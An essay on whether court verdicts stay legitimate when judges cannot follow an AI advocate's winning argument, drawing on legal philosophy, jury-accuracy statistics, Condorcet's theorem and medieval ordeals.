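# Are verdicts legitimate when the tribunal cannot understand the winning argument?

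## What makes a verdict legitimate

The state enforces what courts decide, so a verdict can take away people's money, homes, patents or years of their freedom, whether or not they ever agreed to let the court decide. Philosophers and lawyers use the word "legitimacy" when they discuss what gives a court the right to do this. People usually picture a trial in which the judge or jury understood the winning argument and found it better than the losing one. Trials may not fit that picture if AI systems argue cases better than people, which raises the question of whether a verdict keeps its moral standing when the judge, the jury and the public cannot follow the winning argument.

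### Correct, valid, legitimate, accepted

Suppose Smith borrowed money from Jones, repaid it in cash and lost the receipt. Jones sues. The judge hears them both, believes Jones, and orders Smith to pay again. The verdict is incorrect because Smith no longer owed the money. It is still legally valid, because a court with power over the case reached it by the procedure the law requires and no higher court has overturned it.

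Whether the verdict is legitimate is a separate question. Legitimacy is the moral right of a tribunal (whoever decides the case, such as a judge, panel, jury or arbitrator) to have its verdict enforced and respected, even by those who think it wrong. Smith knows the verdict is wrong, so a defender of the court must be able to explain to Smith in particular why it should still be enforced and respected. The court's perceived legitimacy is whether Smith, Jones and their neighbours in fact accept its verdicts as rightful, which surveys and experiments can measure.

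Validity, legitimacy and perceived legitimacy can each exist without the others. A court that silences one party because of race may be following a racist statute to the letter, in which case its verdict is valid but not legitimate. A scrupulous court can reach a legitimate verdict that the public holds in contempt because of a false rumour about the judge. Fallon's *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (2005) similarly distinguishes legal, sociological and moral legitimacy in constitutional law. *Sociological* there means roughly what *perceived* means here. *Originalism and Legitimacy* (2020) distinguishes sociological from moral legitimacy by whether the speaker endorses the system. An observer can report that a population accepts its legal system without endorsing that system, but to call the system morally legitimate is to endorse it. The German sociologist Max Weber used the word "legitimacy"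 only in the descriptive sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he traced people's willingness to obey to their faith in tradition, in a leader's charisma or in the legality of rules.

Acceptance matters a great deal in practice, since no court has enough bailiffs to collect every debt by force, but it is poor evidence of moral right. *Procedural Justice* (Solum, 2004), an article on civil trials, notes that manipulation or deception could produce acceptance. Good performance doesn't guarantee acceptance either. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) gives the example of social media companies, which gave people far more access to an audience but still faced a crisis of trust over who had put them in charge.

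Authority is the power to create duties in others by deciding, which is different from being right. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this kind of power to promising: by promising, I give myself a new duty, and an authority gives other people new duties by issuing directives. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) distinguishes authority from legitimacy, which he limits to whether it is permissible for the state to issue and enforce its commands. On that narrower definition, legitimacy settles whether the bailiff does wrong by taking Smith's car, while authority settles whether Smith ought to pay before any bailiff comes. Some philosophers think a state can have the permission without the power, so an argument for one is not automatically an argument for the other.

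### Reasons, reliability, procedure

What Solum calls the hard question of procedural justice is how people can regard themselves as obligated by a judgment that they believe, or even know, to be mistaken. A judgment's authority cannot come only from the law it applies, because courts make mistakes. Trials are what John Rawls called imperfect procedures, which have a right answer but no method sure to reach it, and a nearly perfect system would cost more than any society could afford. Legitimacy must therefore rest on something other than the correctness of the particular verdict, and writers on the subject have proposed three main candidates.

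A verdict's legitimacy depends first on reasons that the parties and the public can follow. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the American legal theorist Lon Fuller (1978) compared how people take part in different kinds of decision. Voters take part by voting and traders by agreeing, and neither has to justify their choice to anybody. Litigants can take part only by presenting proofs and arguments, so if the decision makes no pretence to rationality, Fuller wrote, their participation has lost its purpose and the whole proceeding is a farce. Reasons also have practical benefits, which English judges have explained in a line of cases collected by the barrister Simon Hill (2026) in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (2000), the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the trial judge's 29-page judgment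 did not explain why the judge preferred one side's experts. The court held that without reasons, losers cannot tell whether the judge went wrong and so lose their chance of an appeal, and that having to write reasons makes a judge think harder.

Reliability, the share of verdicts that are correct by a standard independent of the trial, has an equally direct appeal. People go to court to recover what others owe them, and they want criminal courts to convict the guilty and free the innocent. Estlund remarks that if trials picked out the guilty at random, it would be hard to see why vigilantes or jailers should give them much weight. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the more general claim that a person normally has authority over others if following that person's directives would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than following their own judgment would. The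 law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) applies this idea to machines in *Chief Justice Robots*. He argues that we should judge the output and ignore the method, as we would with a computer that diagnosed illness reliably. His test would compare the software with, say, ten average human performers. Expert evaluators would not know which entries came from the machine, and the software would need only to equal the average. On this view, anyone who would give up accuracy to keep explanations should be ready to justify that choice to the additional innocent people in prison.

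The case for fair procedure begins with Smith, a losing litigant who knows from the judge's reasons that the verdict rests on a false belief. It is no comfort to Smith that the court decides nine cases in ten correctly. But the court can still reply that Smith had notice of the claim and a chance to be heard by an impartial judge, in a process that struck a reasonable balance between accuracy and cost. Solum concludes that only just procedures can give legitimate authority to incorrect outcomes. He draws an analogy with legislation, where a benevolent dictator who reliably issued excellent laws would still have no right to rule. Similarly, a court that binds people without giving them a right to take part acts illegitimately, even if its judgment is correct, its methods are reliable and a hearing would have changed nothing.

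Few people base legitimacy on accuracy, fair process or published reasons alone. Solum argues that fair process is not enough by itself, since it could not redeem a court with systematically skewed results. Volokh expects that AI judges will have to publish opinions, but mainly because the public would not otherwise find them credible, which makes reasons a matter of perceived legitimacy. The sharpest disagreement is over whether a system that is accurate on average can bind a person whose case it gets wrong. One could argue that it can, because everyone would have agreed in advance to the most accurate system available. Solum answers that a litigant's case may be of a type that the system handles badly, and that people bargaining in advance would have insisted on a hearing as well as accuracy. The first reply seems to call for measuring reliability separately for each type of case, which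 a defender of reliability can accept. The second is harder for that defender to accommodate, because it implies that people would value a hearing even if they knew it would not improve the result.

### Four degrees of not understanding

To follow an argument is to be able to say in one's own words why the conclusion holds, and to notice if a step failed. A tribunal can fall short of that by different distances:

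1. It could not have invented the argument but can follow it.
2. It can check each step but cannot grasp the whole.
3. It cannot judge the steps, and relies on how the other side responds.
4. It receives only a conclusion.

A tribunal does not need to be able to invent an argument to give a legitimate verdict on it. Litigants hire good lawyers so that judges will hear arguments they would not have thought of. Checking an argument without understanding it is stranger, but people do it when they verify a long calculation line by line and still have no idea why it came out as it did. Such a checker meets half of the definition, because they would catch a bad step but could not explain the result.

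Courts have long relied on argument between the parties. In a 1911 judgment on a patent dispute over a chemical product, the American judge Learned Hand complained that the legal system let a man ignorant of the rudiments of chemistry rule on such questions. Halle's *Avoiding Those Wearing Propeller Hats*, a comment on expert juries for patent trials, opens with the passage. Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, later called it an "absurdity" that judges decide patent appeals knowing little or nothing about the technology beyond what counsel tell them. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, describe the expert witness as a paradox because courts call experts to help judges and jurors with matters they don't understand, then ask the same judges and jurors to spot the misleading experts. Saks (2023) calls falling back on which expert seems more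 credible "more of an illusion than a solution".

English courts allow something close to deciding for an argument the judge cannot understand. In *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), the leading case on a judge's duty to give reasons, the Court of Appeal held that a judge need not match the experts' expertise. The judge may prefer one expert as better qualified or plainly more objective, as long as the judgment makes that reason clear.

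At the lowest degree of understanding, a tribunal has only a number from a piece of software or a one-line opinion, with no reasons to support it. People can understand the same case to different degrees. A jury may follow all the evidence and then announce only "guilty", which leaves the defendant and the public with a conclusion but no reasons.

### The patent case

When Volokh wrote in 2019, software that could write a persuasive brief was hypothetical. IBM's debating program had just faced a human champion in public and, in Volokh's judgment, had not won. By 2026, experimenters were reporting that AI systems out-persuade human experts, and lawyers had AI drafting tools. Judges' duties to the loser have not changed. On 23 January 2026, in *Keizon Green v Nursing and Midwifery Council*, the English High Court again summarised the law on reasons, drawing on earlier judgments in which the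 purpose of the duty is to let losing parties know why they have lost. A judge may soon have to give those reasons when no person in the courtroom can follow the winning argument.

In an invented example, the patent case, a judge sitting alone hears a patent suit. One side uses an AI advocate (an AI system that prepares or presents a party's case), which files an argument of 4,000 linked steps. Every step the judge tests looks right, and the other side finds no error, but she cannot explain in her own words why the conclusion follows from the steps. She rules for the side with the AI advocate, and the losing side asks her why.

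She has checked some steps herself and relies on the opponent's failure to find a fault in the others. Checking all 4,000 steps at ten minutes each would take her about 667 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work. If she tests 200 steps chosen at random and exactly one of the 4,000 is bad, she has a 5% chance of finding it. Suppose instead that the conclusion needs every step, and that each step independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. The chance that the whole argument is sound is then 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2%. If each step has a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong, it is about 67%. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so these are not the odds that her ruling is right. But finding no errors in her sample is weak evidence that the whole argument is sound, so much depends on how able the opponent was to find a mistake.

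On the undemanding reading of the duty to give reasons, the tribunal can report which steps it tested and that nobody found an error. The loser then knows what persuaded the tribunal, but not why the winning side is right about the patent. Courts tolerate the same gap when a judge prefers one expert to another, but in those trials a human expert follows the reasoning and has to answer questions about it. Here there may be no such expert. Fuller's argument seems to favour a stricter reading, on which the loser must have reasons that a person could state and dispute, and the tribunal has not yet given any.

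Someone who cares about reliability would ask for a track record. If arguments that survive this sort of checking turn out right more often than judges do in ordinary patent suits, the ruling stands even though the judge cannot follow the argument. This is hard to measure. For questions of law, and of how law applies to facts, Volokh would test AI judges by whether they persuade a panel of experienced retired judges, because he thinks panellists persuaded by an argument have accepted its reasoning. But a panel reading these 4,000 steps would be in the same position as the judge, persuaded but unable to follow them. For findings of fact, Volokh proposes using sample cases in which some witnesses lie and others tell the truth. The patent case needs something like this second test, such as planting errors in arguments and counting how many get past the judge and the opponent.

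The loser had notice, received the filing and had the right to attack it before an impartial judge. Solum's condition is a *meaningful* opportunity to take part, which depends on what the loser could do with the argument's 4,000 steps. A party with a comparable AI advocate and several months to prepare had a real chance to answer, but a party with two human lawyers and three weeks may have had the same formal rights without that chance.

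## Rawls on trials whose results nobody can check

The loser in the patent case may accept that the hearing was fair and still ask whether the ruling was right. Usually nobody can tell them, since the trial was the most serious attempt anyone will make to find out. Whether a fair trial settles the question by itself depends on how fair procedures relate to right results, and most writers on that subject start from three cases described by the American philosopher John Rawls.

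### A cake, a trial and a bet

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) illustrates perfect procedural justice with a group of people who want to share a cake equally. One of them cuts it, the others choose their pieces, and the cutter gets whatever is left. A cutter who wants as much cake as possible and can cut accurately will make the pieces equal, because the others would leave the smallest piece. The procedure is perfect because the group has an independent standard for the right result, equal shares, and the procedure is sure to meet it. Rawls thought such cases rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

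In gambling, by contrast, no division of the money is correct in advance. Suppose some friends spend an evening making voluntary bets, nobody cheats, and every bet has an expected gain of zero. The final division is fair because fair bets led to it, even if one friend ends up with most of the money. This is pure procedural justice. The result is fair only if the friends actually make the bets. Fair bets could have produced almost any division, so a thief who ended up with most of the money could not defend himself by saying that he might have won it.

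Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice is the criminal trial. As with the cake, there is a standard for the right result: the court should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence. Whether the defendant did so is already a fact before the trial opens. But no rules of evidence and procedure always lead to the right result, so even if everyone in court follows the law carefully, the jury may convict an innocent person or free a guilty one. Lawmakers can at most choose rules that give the right result most of the time and fit with the other aims of the law.

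### Why a fair trial does not make its verdict just

Rawls's account is easy to accept when somebody later finds out what happened, but that is unusual. About 95% of felony convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas in routine hearings at which nobody presents evidence. Appeals do little to help, since they generally deal only with procedural errors and rarely exonerate anyone, according to *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse*. If nobody ever finds out the right answer, it can seem to serve no purpose. One might then drop the idea of a right answer and treat the trial like the evening of bets, so that whatever verdict a fair trial produces is just. This would also resolve the patent case, since a judge who gave both sides a fair hearing could not have ruled wrongly.

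Suppose, however, that a jury convicts a woman of a robbery she did not commit, after a trial in which the police, lawyers and jurors all did their jobs well. Unlike a gambler who loses fair bets, she has grounds for complaint, because she is in prison for what somebody else did, whether or not anyone ever discovers the mistake. If a DNA test later identifies the robber, the state ought to release her. It is hard to see why it should if the fair trial had made her conviction just. Rawls himself calls such a conviction a miscarriage of justice and an injustice, although it "springs from no human fault". The argument for pure procedural justice confuses the claim that nobody can find the right answer with the claim that there isn't one. Only the second claim would make a trial like a bet, and it is false in the robbery case.

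Trials also differ from the friends' gambling because defendants do not choose to stand trial, and Rawls makes choosing to take part a condition of a fair bet.

Estlund's remark about trials that pick out the guilty at random applies here too. In an argument about democracy in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, he points out that nothing could be fairer between two sides than a coin flip. He concludes that a decision's legitimacy must come partly from the procedure's tendency to get things right, and he explains why a wrong verdict can be binding in the same way.

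The pure view is more appealing for some of the other questions that courts decide. It isn't obvious that there is one correct sum of money for the loss of a finger, and a fair hearing may partly determine the sum. Patent suits probably contain questions of both kinds. Whether an earlier document describes the same invention is close to a plain fact, but whether the invention would have been obvious to a skilled engineer leaves more room for judgment. Most disputes that reach court, though, depend at least partly on what happened. For those, it matters how often the tribunal is right, and someone has to estimate that without knowing the correct verdicts.

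### Asking the judge

The usual method is to ask a second person to decide the same case. In the 1950s the lawyer Harry Kalven and the social scientist Hans Zeisel sent questionnaires to American judges presiding over jury trials, asking for the jury's verdict and the verdict the judge would have given. Their book *The American Jury* (1966) reports answers from 555 judges about 3,576 criminal trials. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials, on conviction in 64% and on acquittal in 14%. In 19% the judge would have convicted someone the jury acquitted, and in only 3% the judge would have acquitted someone the jury convicted.

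The 78% figure depends on how one counts hung juries. These juries, which cannot agree on a verdict, made up 5.5% of the sample. Kalven and Zeisel counted half of them as convictions and half as acquittals. Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues point out in *The Hung Jury* that this split rested only on one experienced prosecutor's estimate that about half of such cases ended as an acquittal would, because a second jury acquitted or the prosecution gave up. Counting hung juries as disagreeing with the judge gives 75.4%. Leaving them out gives about 80%.

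Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated Kalven and Zeisel's comparison with trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, DC and Maricopa County, Arizona. Treating hung juries the same way, they found 75% agreement, which is statistically indistinguishable from the older result. Agreement ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% in Maricopa County. Some of this variation may reflect which cases went to trial in each place, since prosecutors and defence lawyers bargain with the reputation of local juries in mind. The judges also gave their verdicts only on a questionnaire, and might have decided differently if those verdicts had been binding.

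### From agreement to accuracy

A rate of agreement is not a rate of accuracy, but with some assumptions one can get from one to the other. Suppose that judge and jury each reach the right verdict with probability *p*, and that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. They are both right in *p*² of cases and both wrong in (1 − *p*)². A criminal verdict has only two possible values, so if both are wrong they have also agreed. Their rate of agreement, *A*, is therefore

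*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = ½(1 + √(2*A* − 1)).

If *A* is 0.78, the square root of 0.56 is about 0.75 and *p* is about 0.87, so judge and jury would each be right in about seven cases out of eight.

The equation has a second solution, an accuracy of about 13%. A judge and jury who were each wrong in seven cases out of eight would also agree 78% of the time. The agreement figures can't rule this out, so one has to assume that courts do better than chance.

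In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (2007), the statistician Bruce Spencer made this reasoning more rigorous by treating the judge's verdict as a second, fallible reading of the same case rather than as the correct one. Leaving out hung juries, he estimated that juries were right in 89% of Kalven and Zeisel's cases and 87% of the newer ones. He presents these figures as upper limits because they are too high if judges are more accurate than juries, which he thinks likely on average, or if judge and jury tend to make the same mistakes. His general formula has a term for each possibility. If shared influences account for 6.5 percentage points of the agreement in the newer cases, the estimate falls from 87% to 82%, and if they account for 11.5 points, it falls to 78%.

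Spencer also fitted a more elaborate model to the newer trials, using judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence, and estimated the jury's accuracy at 83% to 85%. In his preferred version, about one convicted defendant in ten was not guilty, with a standard error of three percentage points. An innocent defendant had a 25% chance of conviction by the jury and a 37% chance by the judge, with larger standard errors of seven and nine points. The data covered only 290 trials, from four places not chosen to be representative, and Spencer writes that the estimates are "no basis for action other than future studies".

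Another difficulty is that a verdict can be correct in two senses. Spencer distinguishes the verdict an all-knowing observer would give from the verdict the evidence in court justified. If a guilty man goes free because the prosecution's evidence was thin, the verdict is wrong in the first sense and right in the second. Rawls's standard is the first, but the statistics may partly track the second, because a judge and jury who both acquit for lack of proof look the same in the data as a judge and jury who both recognise an innocent man. Some disagreements between judge and jury may not be mistakes about the facts, since a jury may acquit a sympathetic defendant it knows is guilty. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber 2010) recounts Kalven and Zeisel's view that close evidence "liberated" jurors to act on values outside the law.

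### Looking harder at the same convictions

One can also check verdicts by seeing which are later overturned. This doesn't work for most crimes, because nobody reinvestigates them. Death sentences in the United States are the exception, because defendants on death row nearly always have lawyers and courts review their cases repeatedly. Death sentences are less than a tenth of 1% of American prison sentences, but they accounted for about 12% of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012.

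Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, used the scrutiny that death sentences receive to estimate how often innocent people are sentenced to death. Of the 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004, 117, or 1.6%, won exoneration through proceedings that began by the end of 2004. This figure understates the rate of false conviction, because many of the 7,482 had arrived on death row only recently. Others had moved from death row to a life sentence, after which lawyers and judges mostly stopped looking for errors, and prisoners won exoneration at about an eighth of the previous rate.

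So Gross and colleagues estimated how many would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat of execution. They borrowed a method that medical researchers use when patients drop out of a trial before anyone knows whether the treatment worked. For each point in time, they calculated what fraction of the people still on death row won exoneration, then combined these fractions over the years. The cumulative figure after 21.4 years was 4.1% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%).

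The method is sound only if the people who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed, and Gross and colleagues do not believe this. They expect innocence to be less common among the 943 who were executed, because courts take most care when an execution is near, and more common among the 2,675 who were resentenced to prison, because doubts about guilt make judges and governors more willing to spare someone's life. When they assumed that none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated and that the resentenced ones had twice the average chance, the estimate rose to 4.4%. Exoneration is also an imperfect sign of innocence. If one in ten of the exonerated were guilty, the estimate would drop from 4.1% to 3.7%. But the calculation also treats as guilty all 216 people who had stayed on death row for longer than 21.4 years. On balance, Gross and colleagues regard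 4.1% as conservative.

They also warn against applying the figure to other crimes. Prosecutors may pursue weak murder cases that they would drop if nobody had died. The figure also covers only convictions, not guilty people whom juries acquitted. It doesn't contradict Spencer's one in ten, which concerned non-capital felonies and came from a different kind of inference.

Gross and colleagues counted only errors that somebody eventually exposed. A conviction that rests on an argument nobody ever faults leads to no exoneration, so their method counts it as correct.

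### One argument that fools everybody

Such arguments cause a worse problem for the agreement method, because they raise its estimate of accuracy while making verdicts less accurate. In the earlier calculation, the judge and jury were each right 87% of the time and agreed in 78% of cases. Suppose that in a fifth of all cases one side now has a brilliant misleading argument that persuades both of them of the wrong verdict, and the other cases are unchanged. They now agree in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.78, or about 82%, of all cases, which raises the formula's estimate of their accuracy to 90%. But each is now right in only 0.8 × 87%, or about 70%, of cases.

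| Cases in which one argument misleads both | Judge and jury agree | Accuracy estimated from agreement | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 87% | 87% |
| 10% | 80% | 89% | 79% |
| 20% | 82% | 90% | 70% |
| 40% | 87% | 93% | 52% |

Spencer's formula would give the right answer if we knew how much of the agreement was due to shared mistakes (about 24 percentage points in the 20% row), but that number can't be worked out from the table of verdicts. Researchers who test AI debate avoid this problem by using questions whose answers they already know, which courts can rarely do.

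Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, and a judge has no special protection against a confident expert who is wrong, so the real figures must already include some shared error. Spencer concedes that his more elaborate model ignores strong but misleading evidence. Such evidence is common in known wrongful convictions. Of the American exonerations counted in *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, 64.7% involved perjury or a false accusation and 29% involved false or misleading forensic evidence, with many cases involving several causes.

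Shared error also weakens the evidence that juries understand difficult cases. Kalven and Zeisel found that judges and juries agreed about as often in difficult cases as in easy ones. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* reports this finding for personal injury suits, where agreement was 79%, and notes that it suggests juries had no trouble with comprehension. Eisenberg and colleagues likewise found little sign that complexity explains disagreement in criminal cases. It is fair to infer that juries understood the difficult cases if the judges did. But if neither understood them and both sided with the more persuasive party, they would agree just as often.

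Rawls attributed miscarriages of justice to a "fortuitous combination of circumstances", such as an honest witness with poor eyesight and an unlucky resemblance. An advocate who searches for whatever will persuade the tribunal is not a chance circumstance. Misleading arguments would turn up most often where a skilled side has a weak case, so an accuracy rate measured before such advocates existed would be a poor guide to their cases. This is the main difficulty in defending the ruling in the patent case on grounds of reliability. The judge was persuaded and the opponent found no error, but we would expect the same if the argument had misled them both.

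### Why more jurors do not help

Two deciders can share a mistake, but perhaps a larger number would not. That hope draws on a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. In the theorem, voters choose between two answers, one of them correct. If they vote independently and each has the same probability, greater than a half, of being right, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%.

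Dietrich and Spiekermann note in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem presupposes an objectively correct answer, so it would be no use to someone who thought of trials as pure procedural justice. Rawls's kind of trial has such an answer, but the theorem also requires the jurors' errors to be independent. The errors of the 101 voters cancel out only if they are separate. The other jurors can outvote one who misheard a date and another who disliked the defendant's manner, but no majority is left to correct the error if all of them have accepted the same bad argument.

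Condorcet's theorem treats each juror's vote as a separate signal of the truth. But jurors in a trial have access to the truth only through one shared body of evidence, so their votes are signals of what that evidence seems to show. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically below 1. In the example above, where an argument misleads everybody in a fifth of cases, no jury of any size can be right more than 80% of the time.

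Larger juries would still help in that example, raising accuracy from 70% to nearly 80% by removing the jurors' separate mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend this modest version of the theorem, that larger groups are more reliable, but reject the claim that huge groups are infallible. But the measured accuracy would be further from the truth, because two very large juries that heard the same trial would agree almost every time, and the formula would rate them both at close to 100%.

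Dietrich and List also proved that if the law counts a small enough doubt as reasonable, a jury of any size may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If evidence of a certain kind misleads one time in ten, then a thousand jurors who all vote to convict on it still leave a doubt of about one in ten. The first few dozen votes are enough to show that the evidence is persuasive, and the rest don't reduce the doubt about whether it is misleading.

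To get below that limit, a court needs evidence unaffected by the misleading argument. DNA testing after conviction provided such evidence for 18 of the 142 people exonerated from death row since 1973, without anyone having to weigh the original testimony again. In the patent case, ten more judges reading the same 4,000 steps would add little, but an engineer who built and tested the device might add a great deal.

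## Trial by ordeal and trial by combat

Medieval courts relied on evidence they thought no advocate could distort, because it came from God. From the ninth century to the thirteenth, judges across Europe sent defendants in their hardest cases to an ordeal, a physical test whose result they took as God's judgment. Other cases ended in judicial combat, a fight between the parties or their champions. A burned hand or a beaten champion didn't show why one side was right, yet courts enforced these verdicts for centuries.

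### Iron and water

In *Ordeals* (2012), the economist Peter Leeson describes three main tests. In the hot iron test, a priest heated a piece of iron in the church and the accused carried it nine paces, or nine feet under an English law of 928. The iron weighed one pound, or three if the charge was grave. In the hot water test, the accused reached into a boiling cauldron for a ring or a stone, up to the wrist or, on a grave charge, the elbow. After either test, the priest wrapped and sealed the hand, then inspected it on the third day. In the cold water test, the priest's helpers tied the accused up and lowered them into a pool. Those who sank were judged innocent and those who floated guilty because, as the ninth-century archbishop Hincmar of Reims explained, pure water would reject the body of a liar.

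*The Legitimacy of Medieval Proof* (Ho, 2003) quotes an English law on how the accused prepared for the ordeal. They had to live on bread, water, salt and herbs for three days, attend mass each day, take communion and swear they were innocent.

Courts used ordeals when they lacked better proof. Current Affairs' *Trial by Combat and the Myths of Our Modern Legal System* (2021) points out that people could also prove a case by sworn testimony, documents or a jury. If the defendant confessed or reliable witnesses came forward, the judges convicted without an ordeal. In a weaker case, a defendant of good standing could swear that he was innocent, often with a set number of oath-helpers who swore in support. Ordeals were left for people whose oaths the court would not accept, such as serfs, foreigners, perjurers and anyone with a bad reputation. English courts used ordeals almost entirely for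 serious crimes like killing, robbery and arson, while continental courts also used them in some civil disputes. Ordeals suited accusations of adultery, heresy and magic, which rarely had witnesses.

Interpreting the result of an ordeal took judgment. The English rules required the priest to check whether the burned hand was "clean or foul" but did not define either word. Without disinfectant any burn would fester a little, so the priest had to decide how much was too much. In the cold water ordeal, people disagreed about whether the accused had to reach the bottom and whether the hair had to go under.

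In northern Spain and Portugal, the person who underwent the ordeal of the cauldron was often a neutral stand-in. Barrett (2024), in *Lincoln Readings of Texts, Materials, and Contexts*, collected 29 charters that mention the ordeal, the latest from 1031. In one dispute from the late tenth century, two bishops claimed the same group of dependants. A priest called Salamiro took burning stones out of the cauldron in front of more than fifty witnesses. He returned three or four days later with unmarked skin, and the losing bishop gave way. None of the charters records a failure. Barrett presumes that the organisers adjusted the temperature, since they wanted God, not the judges, to take responsibility for the decision.

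### Hired fighters

Judicial combat decided both criminal accusations and property disputes. In English criminal cases, the accuser and the accused fought in person with weapons of wood and horn that looked like short pickaxes. The accused won if he lasted until the stars came out, and was hanged if he lost.

In English land disputes, champions fought on behalf of the parties. In theory the claimant's champion was a witness, who swore that he or his father had seen the claimant's family in possession of the land. So many champions swore this falsely that Parliament dropped the oath in 1275.

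The quality of the champions could settle a case before the fight began. *The Intellectual Preparation for the Canon of 1215 against Ordeals* (Baldwin, 1961) describes a dispute of 1179 between a Paris abbey and its tenants over the services they owed. Neither side had authentic charters, so King Louis VII ordered a duel. The tenants' champions were frightened when they saw the abbey's champions, and they left the field. The king confirmed that the tenants owed the services, and later two popes did too.

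The Paris theologian Peter the Chanter, who died in 1197, asked why litigants chose champions for their skill at arms. If God decided the fight, an old and feeble man would do just as well, and his victory would be a clearer miracle. The choice of strong champions suggests that litigants were unwilling to rely on divine help alone, though they may still have expected God to work through a champion's strength.

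### Why people accepted the results

A law of Charlemagne's dynasty told judges to decide what they clearly knew and leave the rest to God. For a believer, the ordeal was therefore what Rawls calls perfect procedural justice, because a right answer existed beforehand and God, as the judge, was sure to know it. Smith, who repaid a loan but lost the receipt, could complain that the judge had believed the wrong person, but a medieval Smith who failed the ordeal could hardly say that of God.

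Some people always doubted that ordeals revealed God's judgment. In 809 Charlemagne ordered everyone to trust the judgment of God without doubting, which implies that some did not. The English king William Rufus reportedly lost his temper when fifty men accused of taking his deer all passed the ordeal of hot iron, and swore that in future he would judge such people himself instead of leaving them to God's judgment. Under Henry II's laws of 1166 and 1176, people who passed the ordeal but had a very bad reputation still had to leave the country.

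Believers could also explain away a wrong result. If a known criminal passed, perhaps he had confessed to a priest and God had forgiven him. If an innocent man failed, perhaps God was punishing him for another sin. Ho's notes mention an eleventh-century man who failed although he was innocent of stealing a horse, supposedly because he had shaved like a cleric though he was a layman. These explanations protected the belief in God's judgment, but they meant that the ordeal judged a man's whole soul and so was no longer a perfect test of whether he had committed the crime.

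The ritual and the audience would have reassured people with doubts. Equal numbers from each side stood along the walls of the church, and two men from each side certified that the iron was hot enough. The prospect of an ordeal could also be enough to end a dispute. In 1001 a Spanish monastery accused a man named Alfonso of seizing its land. It produced 356 witnesses to his ten. When a stand-in was ready to go to the cauldron, Alfonso confessed and returned the land. Fear of God's verdict, the number of witnesses against him, or both may have led him to confess.

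Historians disagree about how much ordeals had to do with God. Peter Brown argued in 1975 that they helped small communities reach agreement. The ceremony was slow and its result ambiguous, so neighbours had time to settle on a verdict they could all call God's. Robert Bartlett, in *Trial by Fire and Water* (1986), gave more weight to belief and to the rulers and lords who imposed ordeals. Margaret Kerr and two colleagues treated English ordeals as a way to let defendants off, and Stephen White found that litigants in western France often proposed an ordeal as a bargaining move and then dropped it. Some older scholarship called ordeals irrational, whereas Pilarczyk, in *Between a Rock and a Hot Place* (1996), concludes that they were largely rational in their early medieval setting, despite the room for manipulation. Ho objects that explaining ordeals by their social function leaves out what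 participants thought was good about them.

These accounts are partly compatible. Neighbours may well have steered the result, as Brown thought, but the verdict could only calm a feud if the losing family believed that God had decided it. If they had thought their neighbours chose it, they would have had someone to blame.

### Leeson's sorting argument

Leeson argues that ordeals also got the facts right. Suppose a farmer accuses his neighbour of stealing an animal, and the court orders an ordeal by hot water. If the neighbour stole it and believes that God will scald the guilty, he expects to lose the use of his arm and pay a large fine, so he will confess or settle for a smaller penalty. If he is innocent, he expects God to protect him and goes ahead. The priest infers that anyone willing to take the test is innocent, and makes sure that he passes.

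Priests had the means to do this. After the fire was lit, only the priest and the accused could be in the church until the inspection. The iron stayed on dying coals until the priest finished the last prayer, so a longer prayer gave it more time to cool. The priest also sprinkled the hand with holy water and later judged the wound.

If everyone passed, doubters would start to suspect a trick and guilty people would take their chances. Leeson's priests therefore have to fail some of the people who come forward. The calculation is easiest to see with invented numbers. Say that failing costs a defendant 100 and settling costs 40. The defendant thinks there is a 30% chance that God really decides, and a 70% chance that the priest does. If priests fail a share *c* of the people who take the test, then

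- a guilty defendant expects to lose 30 + 70*c* by taking it, and
- an innocent defendant expects to lose 70*c*.

The guilty defendant settles if 30 + 70*c* is more than 40, or *c* is above about 14%. The innocent one goes ahead if 70*c* is less than 40, or *c* is below about 57%. Any failure rate between the two separates the guilty from the innocent. If defendants are more than 40% sure that God decides, the priest doesn't need to fail anybody to separate them.

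The best evidence comes from a register of 308 hot iron ordeal cases from 1208 to 1235, kept at Várad in Hungary, now Oradea in Romania. In 75 cases the parties settled, and in 25 the accuser withdrew. The other 208 defendants underwent the ordeal, and 130 of them, or 62.5%, passed. Red-hot iron should have burned nearly everyone, so Leeson concludes that the priests were arranging the results.

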